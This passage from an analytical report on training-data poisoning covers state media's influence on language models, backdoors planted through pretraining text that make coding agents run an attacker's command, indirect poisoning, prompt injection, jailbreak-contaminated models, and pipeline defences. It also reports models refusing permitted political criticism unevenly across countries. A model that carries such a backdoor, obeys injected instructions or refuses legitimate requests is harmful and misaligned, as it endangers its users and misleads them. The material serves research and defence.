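When answering in Russian, chatbots already draw heavily on openly state-owned media, so a covert network that copies the same articles adds little. The network might become more useful to Moscow if AI companies blocked the state outlets but missed the copies. When the Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 sites in a test on Claude, the number of answers that drew on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number that agreed with a false claim didn't fall, perhaps because Claude found the same claims elsewhere,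 but the sample was too small to show much.

Smaller languages are harder to judge. DFRLab expects the problem to be worse outside English because models have less text to learn from. Pravda's Serbian-language site published 1,112 articles in the two days that the American Sunlight Project sampled, which is about 200,000 a year. Suppose that a crawler collects 2% of them, roughly its rate for the English site, and that a developer has 10 billion tokens of Serbian text. At 400 tokens an article, one year of Pravda would supply

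200,000 × 0.02 × 400 / 10 billion = 0.016%

of the Serbian text if no filter removed any of it. That is sixteen times the rate at which Graf and colleagues saw an effect. The size of the Serbian corpus is invented for illustration, and nobody has tested whether a model that also reads trillions of English tokens would be swayed by it.

Some developers are already taking precautions. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose developers removed Pravda's domains and filtered Russian-language pages by topic before training.

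Yet asking in a small language can also be the safest choice. In the Latvian election study, answers in Latvian cited hostile-state sources less than half as often as answers in English did, presumably because Latvia has its own press and Russian outlets publish little in Latvian.

Building a model for a particular country doesn't reliably protect its users either. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared four open models built on the same base model and further trained for different language communities. When asked in Russian about topics such as Crimea and the killings at Bucha, the model adapted for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most firmly. Many Ukrainians also speak Russian, but a developer in Kyiv who tested only in Ukrainian could miss this weakness.

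## State media and other influence without intent to poison

A government that controls its country's press can change what language models learn without planting text or thinking about AI. It shapes what a whole language community publishes, and crawlers collect that text. A government that writes openly for human readers isn't an attacker in the sense used here, but it may affect models more than the covert networks do.

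The main evidence comes from six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), five of which concern China. The researchers used two collections of what they call state-coordinated media. One holds 530,694 articles from party and commercial newspapers, printed from 2012 to 2022, that the researchers traced to central government scripts. The other holds 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political ideas.

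### Official wording in the corpus

In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl, for pages that shared long runs of words with these articles. They found 3.1 million such pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese pages. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

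Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites. Most matches were partial, because standard official phrases had spread into pages about other things. This probably helps explain why removing duplicates didn't remove the wording, since a page that repeats one official paragraph isn't a copy of another page.

Pages that share official wording outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. This ratio exaggerates the difference because the Wikipedia count includes only pages on Wikipedia's own site. Adding pages elsewhere that share Wikipedia's wording lowers the ratio to about 12 to 1. There is far more text with official wording than any covert network is known to have placed in a corpus, though an English-only filter would discard nearly all of it.

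CulturaX is public, but companies keep their own training data secret, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised official wording. The researchers chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first half of each. The models produced a near copy of the second half for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases. This was at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web pages.

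This is good evidence that the wording appeared somewhere in the models' training data. It doesn't show how much state media the data contained, because the researchers chose phrases that models were likely to memorise. As with the RT article that Llama had memorised, a model's ability to recite the words also doesn't necessarily mean that they affect its opinions.

### What scripted news does to a model

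To test cause and effect, the third study used Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose training data had contained very little Chinese text. Waight and colleagues trained copies of it further on three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar subjects, and general web pages with little or no overlap with state-coordinated media. Each copy then received the same short post-training, mostly in English. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama that had received only the post-training.

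The model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. The table summarises how the models answered one question in Chinese after retraining on 64,000 documents.

| Extra training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
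| General Chinese web pages | Yes, under a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democratic country |

The model was trained on at most 512 tokens of each article, so 6,400 articles came to no more than 3.3 million tokens. But it was trained on them without other text mixed in, and at the end of pretraining, when new text has the most influence. One of the paper's referees objected that commercial models are trained on propaganda mixed with neutral and critical text, and the researchers accept that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training. The effect also weakened when they post-trained the model in Chinese, which a company with many Chinese-speaking users might well do. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers, but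 not how far it has shifted ChatGPT's.

The shift was largest for questions in Chinese, smaller in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and smaller still in Korean. If state media had influenced commercial models in the same way, those models' answers about China should also depend on the language of the question.

### The same question in two languages

The fourth study put political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell which language each was originally in. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers. On questions about China, they picked the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. With language models as judges, the figure for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to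 88.2% for Claude Opus.

The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real people had asked. It also found that, in a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share, about 1.7% of those in Chinese concerned Chinese politics. Nearly half of these asked ChatGPT to write something, often a school essay or a document for work, so a slanted answer could reach people who never used the chatbot.

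These audits measure which of two answers is more favourable, but not which is more accurate or how much they differ. They also can't rule out that people who write in Chinese would be fonder of China even without state control.

The sixth study addresses that problem by comparing 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the country and its government more favourably in the local language than in English. In the freest countries, the descriptions differed little or were slightly more favourable in English. The pattern generally disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States or China instead, so it doesn't arise just because some languages sound more positive. The result is still a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from the others in many ways.

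Waight and colleagues write that "no single piece of evidence is decisive on its own", but argue that state control of the media explains the six results together better than anything else. They seem right about the direction of the effect, but its size is unknown because nobody outside the companies can train a commercial model once with the state's text and once without it.

Most of the models in the paper were out of use by the time it appeared. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers describe repeating the work on newer models. GPT-5.5 showed the same relation between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. Their web page *Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models have memorised more official phrases. Part of that increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models were told to continue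 the text without commentary and could write replies up to four times as long. The new scoring also accepts a match anywhere in the reply, so a longer reply has more chances to match.

### Influence by removal

Besides adding scripted news to a corpus, a state can keep other text out of it through censorship. The researchers point out in Good Authority that if a country bans its media from criticising the government, the training data in its language may contain less criticism.

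Removal can be surprisingly efficient. Suppose that people have written 100 articles about a minister, 60 favourable and 40 critical, and that censors delete 30 of the critical ones. The favourable share rises from 60% to

60 / 70 ≈ 86%.

To reach the same share without deleting anything, the government would have to publish 180 more favourable articles:

(60 + 180) / (100 + 180) ≈ 86%.

No filter can detect what censorship keeps out of the data, just as none can detect the criticism that paid editors removed from Wikipedia. A developer would have to know what people had written before the censorship began, or notice that articles in other languages cover a scandal that the local ones never mention.

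None of the six studies separates the effect of censorship from that of scripting. The general web pages that made Llama more favourable to China's government came mostly from a censored web, so their influence could reflect ordinary opinion, missing criticism or both. Researchers could test this by training one model on the surviving pages and another on the same pages plus archived copies of the pages censors deleted.

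Publishers in freer countries also keep text out of training data, for commercial reasons. FDD (2026), a US think tank, notes that prominent Western news is often behind paywalls and that most major outlets block AI companies' crawlers, while state media stay open. This blocking, described earlier as a data strike, may therefore raise state media's share of the text still available for training, though none of the publishers wants that.

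Censorship can also reach users through a model's refusals. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The board asked ten models to write political criticism, sending the requests from Australia. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about five freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers the board requested against Donald Trump but none of the five against Xi Jinping.

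Some of the refusals cited laws against insulting a monarch, which don't apply to someone in Australia. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. Since all these developers train on large amounts of web text, the difference in refusals probably comes more from their choices in post-training than from anything a government published.

### Whether anyone meant to do it

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. The dates support this view, since the newspapers printed the scripted articles between 2012 and 2022 and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The officials who wrote the scripts can hardly have had chatbots in mind. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) suggests that investments in state media are "paying dividends". That may be true even if the governments never planned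 the effect.

Now that the effect is public knowledge, governments have a reason to produce it deliberately. A government that already scripts the news for its own citizens would pay little extra to make the same articles more available to crawlers. Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian state contractor, show that it already has chatbots in mind.

However, the government may gain less than it appears to. The effect is strongest in the government's own language, and most people who ask questions in that language are already exposed to its newspapers and censorship. Speakers abroad are the more valuable audience. About 71% of the world's Chinese speakers live in mainland China, but many of the rest can read a free press and might get a less critical account from a chatbot. To influence people who ask in English, the government would have to compete with a huge amount of text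 that it doesn't control.

### Where bias ends and attack begins

One objection is that power shapes the press in every language. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs just look at George Washington* argues that the paper's criteria apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources. Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026) quotes Waight herself describing models as learning from "information environments that have already been shaped by institutions and power".

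The researchers' supplement contains an example that involves no propaganda. They asked three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, when children should receive particular vaccines. The most common answer was the timing recommended in the United States. Even where a country's official timing differed, the models gave the American answer 51% to 69% of the time. Nobody had tried to mislead parents, but a parent who followed such an answer might bring a child to the clinic in the wrong month.

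As the objection says, English is not a neutral standard. The researchers repeated the 37-country comparison with Spanish and with Chinese in place of English and got mostly similar results, so the pattern doesn't depend on the English-language press. But a less favourable answer isn't necessarily more accurate. An unfree press differs from a free one in that its critics can't publish a reply for the crawler to collect. This is a difference of degree, since critics in free countries may also lack money or readers.

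When assigning blame, we should distinguish biased data from poisoned data by intent. The scripted articles in commercial newspapers are a borderline case. They conceal their source, but they do so to influence human readers, which makes them covert propaganda rather than data poisoning. If an official orders another thousand such articles because models will learn from them, those articles are poison, even if the text is identical.

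So a developer can't tell by reading a text whether it was meant to poison a model. For choosing training data, that intent matters less than who controlled the text and whether others were free to contradict it. Provenance can help answer those two questions, while intent usually stays hidden until somebody leaks a document.

### Defence with nobody to deter

As with the humour writer, penalties can't deter a government that isn't trying to change a model. Exposure also does little, because the government's newspapers are already on public sale.

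Blocking official websites would remove only a small part of the text, since 88% of the matching pages in CulturaX came from outside known government and news sites. A developer could instead search for the wording, as the researchers did, but would need a good collection of scripts to compare against. Deleting every match would remove up to a quarter of the pages that mention certain leaders or institutions, including accurate reports of who holds which office. It also would not restore the criticism that censors had deleted.

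Adding text is more promising. A developer could license independent journalism in the same language, including work by writers outside the government's reach, and give it more weight in the training mix (covered later with other data-pipeline defences). This is easier for Chinese, which has large communities of writers abroad, than for Turkmen.

Companies could also have the model translate each question into English before answering, which would remove the difference between languages. Waight and colleagues warn that this would hide a symptom of the influence without removing the influence itself. Translation could also make the vaccine problem worse, because the models already lean towards American recommendations.

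Each of these choices requires someone to judge which sources deserve more weight, and a government will call that judgement political whatever the company decides. The researchers recommend publishing the make-up of the training data, which would at least let outsiders see how much of a language's political text comes from government-controlled sources.

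## Criminals and intelligence services seeking a hidden backdoor

The attacker in security papers on data poisoning usually wants to plant a backdoor. Unlike marketers and propagandists, who want as many people as possible to see the result of their work, this attacker needs the backdoor to go unnoticed, because a developer who finds it will remove it.

### What a backdoor could be worth

Backdoors have become more valuable now that language models can act as well as write. A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands on its user's computer, where it can often read access keys and passwords. A criminal who could make a popular agent run a program of their choice could steal from its users, or lock their files and demand a ransom.

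An intelligence service is more likely to want access to one organisation, or a weakness in a system that an adversary relies on. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagined a team that guards critical infrastructure and uses a language model to sort its security alerts. The researchers retrained two open models on 1,000 invented alerts with correct labels, plus roughly 100 malicious alerts about one user that were labelled harmless. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert about that user. Their accuracy on ordinary alerts had risen from less than 20% to 82.7%, so the team would have had good reason to adopt either model.

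Poisoning explains only part of one of these results, because the smaller model already dismissed 71% of the alerts about that user after retraining on correct labels alone. The larger model scored 96% on ordinary alerts when its training data was clean, so a team that trained its own clean version for comparison would have seen that the poisoned one was worse. Karlsen and Eilertsen also supplied the retraining data themselves, which is far easier than poisoning a model through the web.

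Every use of a backdoor gives somebody a chance to discover it. Criminals would have to use theirs often to make money, so it would probably not last long, whereas a spy agency might need its backdoor to work only once.

### What else the money could buy

Corrupting a finished model is much easier than corrupting a training corpus. Many developers give away their models' weights, so anyone can retrain a copy and offer it for download. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French news report, describes a researcher who spent less than $100 to plant a backdoor that could run code remotely or steal data. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery did something similar for under $50. Its model worked normally inside a coding agent until a trigger made it steal login details. Neither figure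 includes the cost of persuading anyone to use the model. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets downloaded for retraining can also make coding agents run malicious code.

Criminals can also exploit the demand for AI without tampering with a model. *MAL-2025-1971*, an entry in the public software vulnerability database OSV, records a malicious package called "deepseekai" in Python's public package index. The name was presumably meant to attract programmers who wanted to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

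Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a web page or email that an assistant will read. *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* explains that this works because language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from text they are asked to summarise. Attackers who only want the assistant to give a false answer can plant documents for it to retrieve. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of such threats, cites an attack that succeeded more than 90% of the time with five planted documents per question.

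| Route | What the attacker has to do | When it can work | Chance to test it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor planted through the web | Get text into a corpus they can't see | A year or more later | Only on models they train themselves |
| Backdoored open model | Persuade people to install it | When somebody installs it | Full |
| Malicious software package | Persuade people to install it | When somebody installs it | Full |
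| Prompt injection | Put text where an assistant will read it | At once | On the live product |
| Phishing | Trick someone into giving up a password | Within hours or days | By seeing who responds |

Prompt injection is the attacker's closest alternative to a planted backdoor. Unless victims happen to supply the trigger themselves, the attacker has to put it where the agent will read it, and could put instructions there instead. In that case, the backdoor helps only if the developer's safeguards would block the instructions but not the trigger.

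Suppose that a criminal spends $5,000 on planting a backdoor, and that four things have to go right. The figures are invented. There is a 20% chance that enough text gets into the corpus, a 10% chance that the behaviour survives training, a 50% chance that the trigger reaches a victim's agent, and a 50% chance that the agent can act without anyone stopping it. The chance of success is then

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%,

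and the theft would have to bring in $1 million to break even, ignoring the delay and the risk of prison. That isn't absurd for a backdoor in an agent with many thousands of users. But the same $5,000 would pay for fifty backdoored open models at $100 each, and the criminal could check that every one of them worked before releasing it.

Intelligence services can wait for results, and they may have targets whose staff are too careful to fall for phishing. Planting text on the web also requires no contact with the target, which makes it easy to deny. But the agency can't choose which developers will collect the text, and its own government may end up using a model with the backdoor. An agency with enough money could instead recruit someone at an AI company, or break in and alter the data after filtering. Lakera, which sells AI security tools, also counts disgruntled employees with access to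 data among the threats.

### A backdoor that survived the making of an agent

Until recently, nobody had shown that poisoned pretraining text could make an agent take an action. Souly's models produced gibberish or switched languages, which would be little use to a thief. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make an agent run a program from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that program at any time, so the backdoor would not go out of date during training.

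The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that writes command-line commands, using three stages of post-training on only clean data. They gave the agents about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and let them try each one 32 times. The table shows results averaged over three training runs for two kinds of trigger, A and B.

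| Parameters | A, single attempt | A, at least one of 32 | B, single attempt | B, at least one of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 92.7% because an attacker may get many chances and needs only one to work. This is reasonable for a criminal who doesn't care which user falls victim. For a spy with one opportunity, the single-attempt results are more relevant, and even the best backdoor worked only about half the time in those.

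Trigger B also seems to have worked on some requests and almost never on others. If every request had the same 1.8% chance, at least one of 32 attempts would succeed about 40% of the time, rather than 10.5%. An attacker who could work out which requests were vulnerable would succeed more often than average.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Without the trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and on one set of ordinary requests they never produced it.

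Post-training, which removed most of the planted brand preferences in Graf's experiments, made these backdoors stronger. In the largest model, trigger A's success over 32 attempts rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after the first stage of post-training, and the two later stages barely changed it. This is probably because a base model hasn't yet learned to respond to requests with commands. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore miss a backdoor that appears later.

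Model size also had opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of a planted preference after post-training, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models acted on the backdoor more often. Clean post-training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, but it contains no examples of the trigger, so it may do little to weaken a backdoor. That could explain the difference, though neither team tested it directly.

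The rise in success with model size is less certain than the averages suggest. Trigger A's success in the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24% to 84% across the three runs. Trigger B averaged 4% in the main experiment, but reached 21% in a model of that size trained on a smaller corpus with a tenth as many poisoned documents. Hu's team expects much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but three sizes and one source of web text are a weak basis for predictions about a model hundreds of times as large. The experiment also left out the further training on selected text that models like Olmo 3 get before post-training.

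### Poison that never shows the behaviour

A developer who searches the corpus for the trigger and the response together can still miss a backdoor. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models secret responses to secret prompts, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data.

The researchers used their own model to search for text that would move the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the secret itself. They call this indirect poisoning. They wanted to protect data rather than attack anyone. The owner of a dataset could hide a secret in it and later check whether someone's model had learned the secret.

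The models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. The researchers checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. A clean model would pass this check for about one in 2,500 tokens. The largest poisoned model passed so often that the probability of this happening by chance was about 1 in 10^55.

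This is overwhelming evidence that the model had trained on the poison, but a thief needs the model to give the secret response, and a response can be among the 20 most likely without the model ever giving it. The researchers did show a poisoned model giving its secret response, but they did not test whether the secret survived post-training.

The method would also be awkward for criminals, who would have to train a model themselves and know how the target model divides text into tokens. The poison was mostly nonsense, and a standard quality classifier rated all of it low quality. For now, attackers who keep the behaviour out of the text have to write something that ordinary filters can easily catch.

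### How much text this would take

The 0.1% poison rate in Hu's experiment came to 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents. If one page in eighty gets in, the rough rate used earlier, an outsider would have to publish 40 million pages to place that many. The Pravda network, which has a staff, has published 15 million articles in more than three years of automated copying.

Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with trigger B in the 4-billion-parameter model. The table shows one training run per rate. The 20% in the top row comes from the best of the three runs that averaged 10.5%.

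| Poison rate | Tokens | Documents | Pages to publish at one in eighty | At least one success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000 | 40 million | 20.0% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 4 million | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 200,000 | 1.4% |

An organised attacker could plausibly publish 200,000 pages, but at that poisoning rate a single attempt succeeded only about once in 1,400 times (0.07%). A criminal with access to many agents might still find that useful, but a spy with one target would not. The lowest poisoning rate succeeded more often than the middle one, probably by chance.

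Hu's team also tried 250 documents, which had been enough to make models produce gibberish in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. In five runs covering all three model sizes, the agents never produced the command. Hu's documents were much shorter than Souly's, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens. But 2,500 of them, with slightly more tokens than Souly's 250, still had almost no effect. Making an agent run a particular command after full post-training evidently takes more text than making a base model produce gibberish.

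Hu's runs can't show whether poisoning a larger corpus depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the corpus, because the two changed together. If the number matters, 500,000 documents would still be enough for a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, but if the share matters, the attacker would need about 30 million. If one published page in eighty reaches the corpus, the attacker would have to publish 2.4 billion pages to get 30 million in, which is more than Common Crawl's whole October 2026 crawl.

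The attacker would also have to write the right kind of text. Hu's team tried two approaches, and the results above are for the more effective one. With the other, trigger A worked in 3.2% of cases in the largest model over 32 attempts, and trigger B in almost none. The team learned this by training many models and comparing them. The largest took four and a half days of pretraining on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which a government could easily afford and a patient criminal could rent. An attacker who skipped this work might publish millions of pages of the wrong kind and never learn why they had no effect.

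### Why nobody has reported a case

There is no confirmed public case of anyone planting a backdoor in a deployed model through web text. None of the few claimed cases holds up well.

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, argue that DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its safety rules on request because it had trained on a public collection of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore such rules. They inferred this from the model's answers and did not compare it with a model trained without the collection. In a similar case, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max had used a search tool, and a security researcher told The Stack that the cause was indirect prompt injection. Lakera reports that xAI's Grok 4 also dropped its safeguards, and suggests that its training data was full of jailbreak prompts posted on X. Lakera's explanation may well be right, but people posted those prompts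 openly to use and share them, so the contamination would be an accident rather than a hidden attack.

Some trigger-like behaviour may arise without planted text. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request included certain political terms. A spy agency might want this behaviour, but CrowdStrike discusses it as a possible side effect of political bias in the model. The case shows that outsiders can find such behaviour in a deployed model without the developer's help.

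The lack of confirmed cases could mean that nobody has tried, that people have tried and failed, or that some backdoors are in place and still hidden. How much it counts against hidden backdoors depends on how easily they come to light. If there are n of them, and each has a chance d of public discovery in any year, the chance that none is known after t years is

(1 − d)^(n × t).

Suppose each backdoor independently has a 5% chance of being exposed each year. After two years, a single backdoor would have a 90% chance of still being secret. The chance that none had been exposed would be 36% with ten backdoors and about 1 in 28,000 with a hundred. The absence of exposed backdoors is therefore good evidence against widespread backdoors but very weak evidence against a few.

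The absence of known backdoors is better evidence about criminals than about spies. A criminal who uses a backdoor to steal from thousands of people leaves victims who will want to know what happened, so each backdoor might have a 50% chance of being discovered in a given year. At that rate, the chance that ten such backdoors would all stay secret for two years is about one in a million. An intelligence agency that saves its backdoor for a war may leave no victims until then.

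Researchers could learn more by looking for the planted text at each stage on its way to a model. The table shows what they should expect to find.

| What has happened | Public crawl archives | Filtered corpora | Models trained on those corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has tried | No planted text | No planted text | No backdoor |
| Filters stopped the attempt | Planted text | No planted text | No backdoor |
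| The text got in but didn't work | Planted text | Planted text | No backdoor |
| A backdoor is hidden | Planted text | Planted text | Backdoor |

Open models such as Olmo 3 are the best place to start looking, because anyone can examine both the corpus and the weights. If researchers found documents that repeatedly tied an odd phrase to a harmful command, they would know that someone had tried to plant a backdoor, and could test whether the models respond to the phrase. Finding nothing would not rule out an attempt, since the researchers might not recognise the text and an attacker may care more about commercial models whose data is private. The section on audits discusses how to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

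Break-ins could also provide evidence of hidden backdoors. If an agent runs a malicious command because of prompt injection, the log of what it read should contain the injected instructions. If the log contains no such instructions, the cause may be in the model's weights. AI companies and their customers hold these logs, and a shared record of unexplained actions would help show whether attackers are using hidden backdoors.

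Most criminals have probably never tried, because they have so many easier options. For intelligence services, there isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right. It is also too early to be much reassured by the absence of known attacks. The 250-document finding appeared in October 2025 and Hu's results a year later. Planted text reaches users slowly through a trained model, so anyone inspired by either paper may not have had time to succeed.

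## Defences at the source and in the data pipeline

Most defences that act before training work on the text, the page it came from or the time it appeared, so a developer can use them to make a corpus harder to poison without knowing who the attacker is or whether there is one. Many exist for other reasons. Site owners remove spam for their readers, and developers filter text because models learn faster from cleaner data. As a result, these defences add little expense, but few people have tested them against someone trying to plant text.

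### Moderation and logins

Planted text does no harm to a corpus if a moderator removes it before the crawler arrives. Wikipedia is the best example, because its editors and bots undo most vandalism within minutes. Ordinary websites have much weaker protection. Graf and colleagues recommend that site owners require an account to comment, limit how fast people can post, and use software that flags repetitive comments.

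A change to one program could make a large difference. WordPress, a popular program for running websites, was present on 85% of the pages where Graf's team found comments. It also accounted for about four fifths of the pages that let people post without an account. If every WordPress site required one, the share of comment pages open to anyone would fall from 23% to about 5%. In a crawl the size of October 2026's, that would leave

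2.16 billion × 0.034 × 0.048 ≈ 3.5 million pages

instead of nearly 17 million. An attacker who needs 6,300 comments to plant a gibberish backdoor would still have plenty of choice, and could also register accounts. Logins therefore work best against people who want a quick result, such as pranksters and the cheapest spammers. They also cost some good text, because people with something useful to add may not bother to register.

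Limits on posting speed have a similar weakness. They catch someone who floods one blog, but a campaign spread across thousands of blogs may look to each owner like a single visitor. A company that handles comments for many sites is better placed to notice the campaign.

Site owners also have little reason to look for this kind of text. A blogger will delete an insult but may well keep a polite remark in praise of Citroën. Deleting that remark would mostly benefit AI companies and their users, so the companies might have to pay for moderation if they want more of it.

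### Checksums and snapshot timing

A checksum is a short value calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Checksums protect datasets that list image addresses instead of storing the images. The dataset's maintainer publishes a checksum for each image, and the user's software discards any download that doesn't match. This stops someone who buys an expired domain and replaces the images on it.

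Checksums protect a dataset only if the download software verifies them. Two older face datasets already had checksums when Carlini and colleagues examined them, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one verified them. Carlini's team added a verification option to the tool that most people use to download the larger datasets.

Strict checksum matching can discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksums. Strict checking would therefore discard the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available, though many of them may have changed for innocent reasons, such as a site resizing its pictures. A more tolerant fingerprint would keep more of them, but Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could make poisoned images that match it.

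Checksums help much less with web text. Common Crawl already stores its own copies, so a checksum would only confirm that every developer has the same copy, including anything an attacker planted before the crawl.

Wikipedia snapshots need a different defence, because the attacker's edit is on the real page when the snapshot copies it. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that attackers would know the day but not the hour. Carlini and colleagues put the average time to catch vandalism on English Wikipedia at 2.5 hours. The chance that a bad edit is live when its article's turn comes would then be

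2.5 / 24 ≈ 10%.

Attackers who can predict the moment to within an hour might succeed about a third of the time, judging by how long bad edits last, so random order would prevent roughly two thirds of their successes. The 6.5% used earlier is a deliberately low estimate of the attacker's chances, so it isn't a fair comparison. The calculation assumes that attackers don't repeat the edit under another name.

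Delaying the snapshot's release would be more effective. Suppose someone edits an article at 11:58 to say that a town's tap water is poisonous, the snapshot copies the article at noon, and an editor removes the claim at 12:20. At present, the claim stays in the snapshot permanently. If Wikipedia held the snapshot for a day, it could apply the 12:20 correction before releasing it.

By Carlini's figures, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. To get 250 poisoned articles into the snapshot, an attacker with perfect timing would need about 500 edits if each had to survive for five minutes, and about 2,500 if each had to survive for a day.

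The waiting period removes almost no good text, since it removes only what editors have rejected, and a day's delay hardly matters to a model that takes months to build. Wikipedia would have to accept corrections only from trusted editors during that period, or attackers could use it to delete good text. This rule fails where the trusted editors are themselves corrupting the text, as they were on Croatian Wikipedia.

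Waiting also does little to stop hoaxes. Judging by how long the known hoaxes on English Wikipedia lasted, extending the wait from a day to a month would only halve the number that got through. Low-traffic articles and smaller language editions benefit least because they have fewer editors.

Developers can get some of this protection without Wikipedia's help. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 in 2025 on Wikipedia text from March 2023, and by then editors had had two years to find mistakes in that text. Before training on an old snapshot, a developer could remove the articles that editors have since deleted. In Chinese Wikipedia, this would remove most of Zhemao's invented Russian history from any older snapshot, but not other people's retellings of it.

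### Blocklists

A blocklist is a list of domains whose pages the pipeline discards. Ettinger and colleagues use one against spam and adult sites, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on an English and Chinese model, describes blocking known malicious domains. Blocking works best against attackers who keep using the same addresses. Poison Fountain's few pages in Common Crawl all came from its developer's own sites, so a very short list would remove them. Blocking the Pravda network removes almost no good text, because the network publishes no original reporting, but blocking Reddit to stop peptide sellers would remove a great deal.

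Attackers can respond by moving to new domains, which are cheap. But blocklists work better for training than for retrieval, because a site only has to be listed by the time training starts. A chatbot that searches the web may find a new site on its first day, before anyone has listed it. Archived pages keep their addresses, so a developer who trains a model in 2026 can use the latest list to remove pages crawled in 2023.

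Blocklists are more useful against a company or network than against a claim that other sites have already republished. In the Global Disinformation Index's retrieval test on Claude, blocking sites did not clearly reduce how often the answers agreed with false claims. Much the same could happen in training. A Wikipedia article that repeats a Pravda story will pass a filter that blocks Pravda, and official Chinese wording mostly reaches the corpus through sites that belong to neither the government nor the press.

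### Comments and provenance

Developers could use what Graf and colleagues call comment-aware extraction, in which software recognises comments and either removes them or filters them separately, so that a planted comment doesn't benefit from the article above it. Their study shows that software can find many comments by looking for the code that common comment systems leave in a page. JoyAI's developers already use a model to remove advertisements and menus line by line, and a similar model could probably learn to remove comments.

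Removing every comment would block this route for marketers, protesters and influence operations, as long as the software recognised the comments. About 3.4% of pages would lose comments but keep their articles. Some of the lost comments would be valuable, such as a reader's warning that a recipe needs half as much salt. Forums are more difficult because their pages consist almost entirely of posts, and software that treated posts as comments would delete the whole discussion.

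Graf's team also proposes provenance-aware filtering, which gives less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Even throwing those pages out completely would cost only

0.034 × 0.226 ≈ 0.8%

of crawled pages. That is a small price compared with the other filters, though the loss would fall heavily on small blogs, which may contain first-hand knowledge that isn't available anywhere else.

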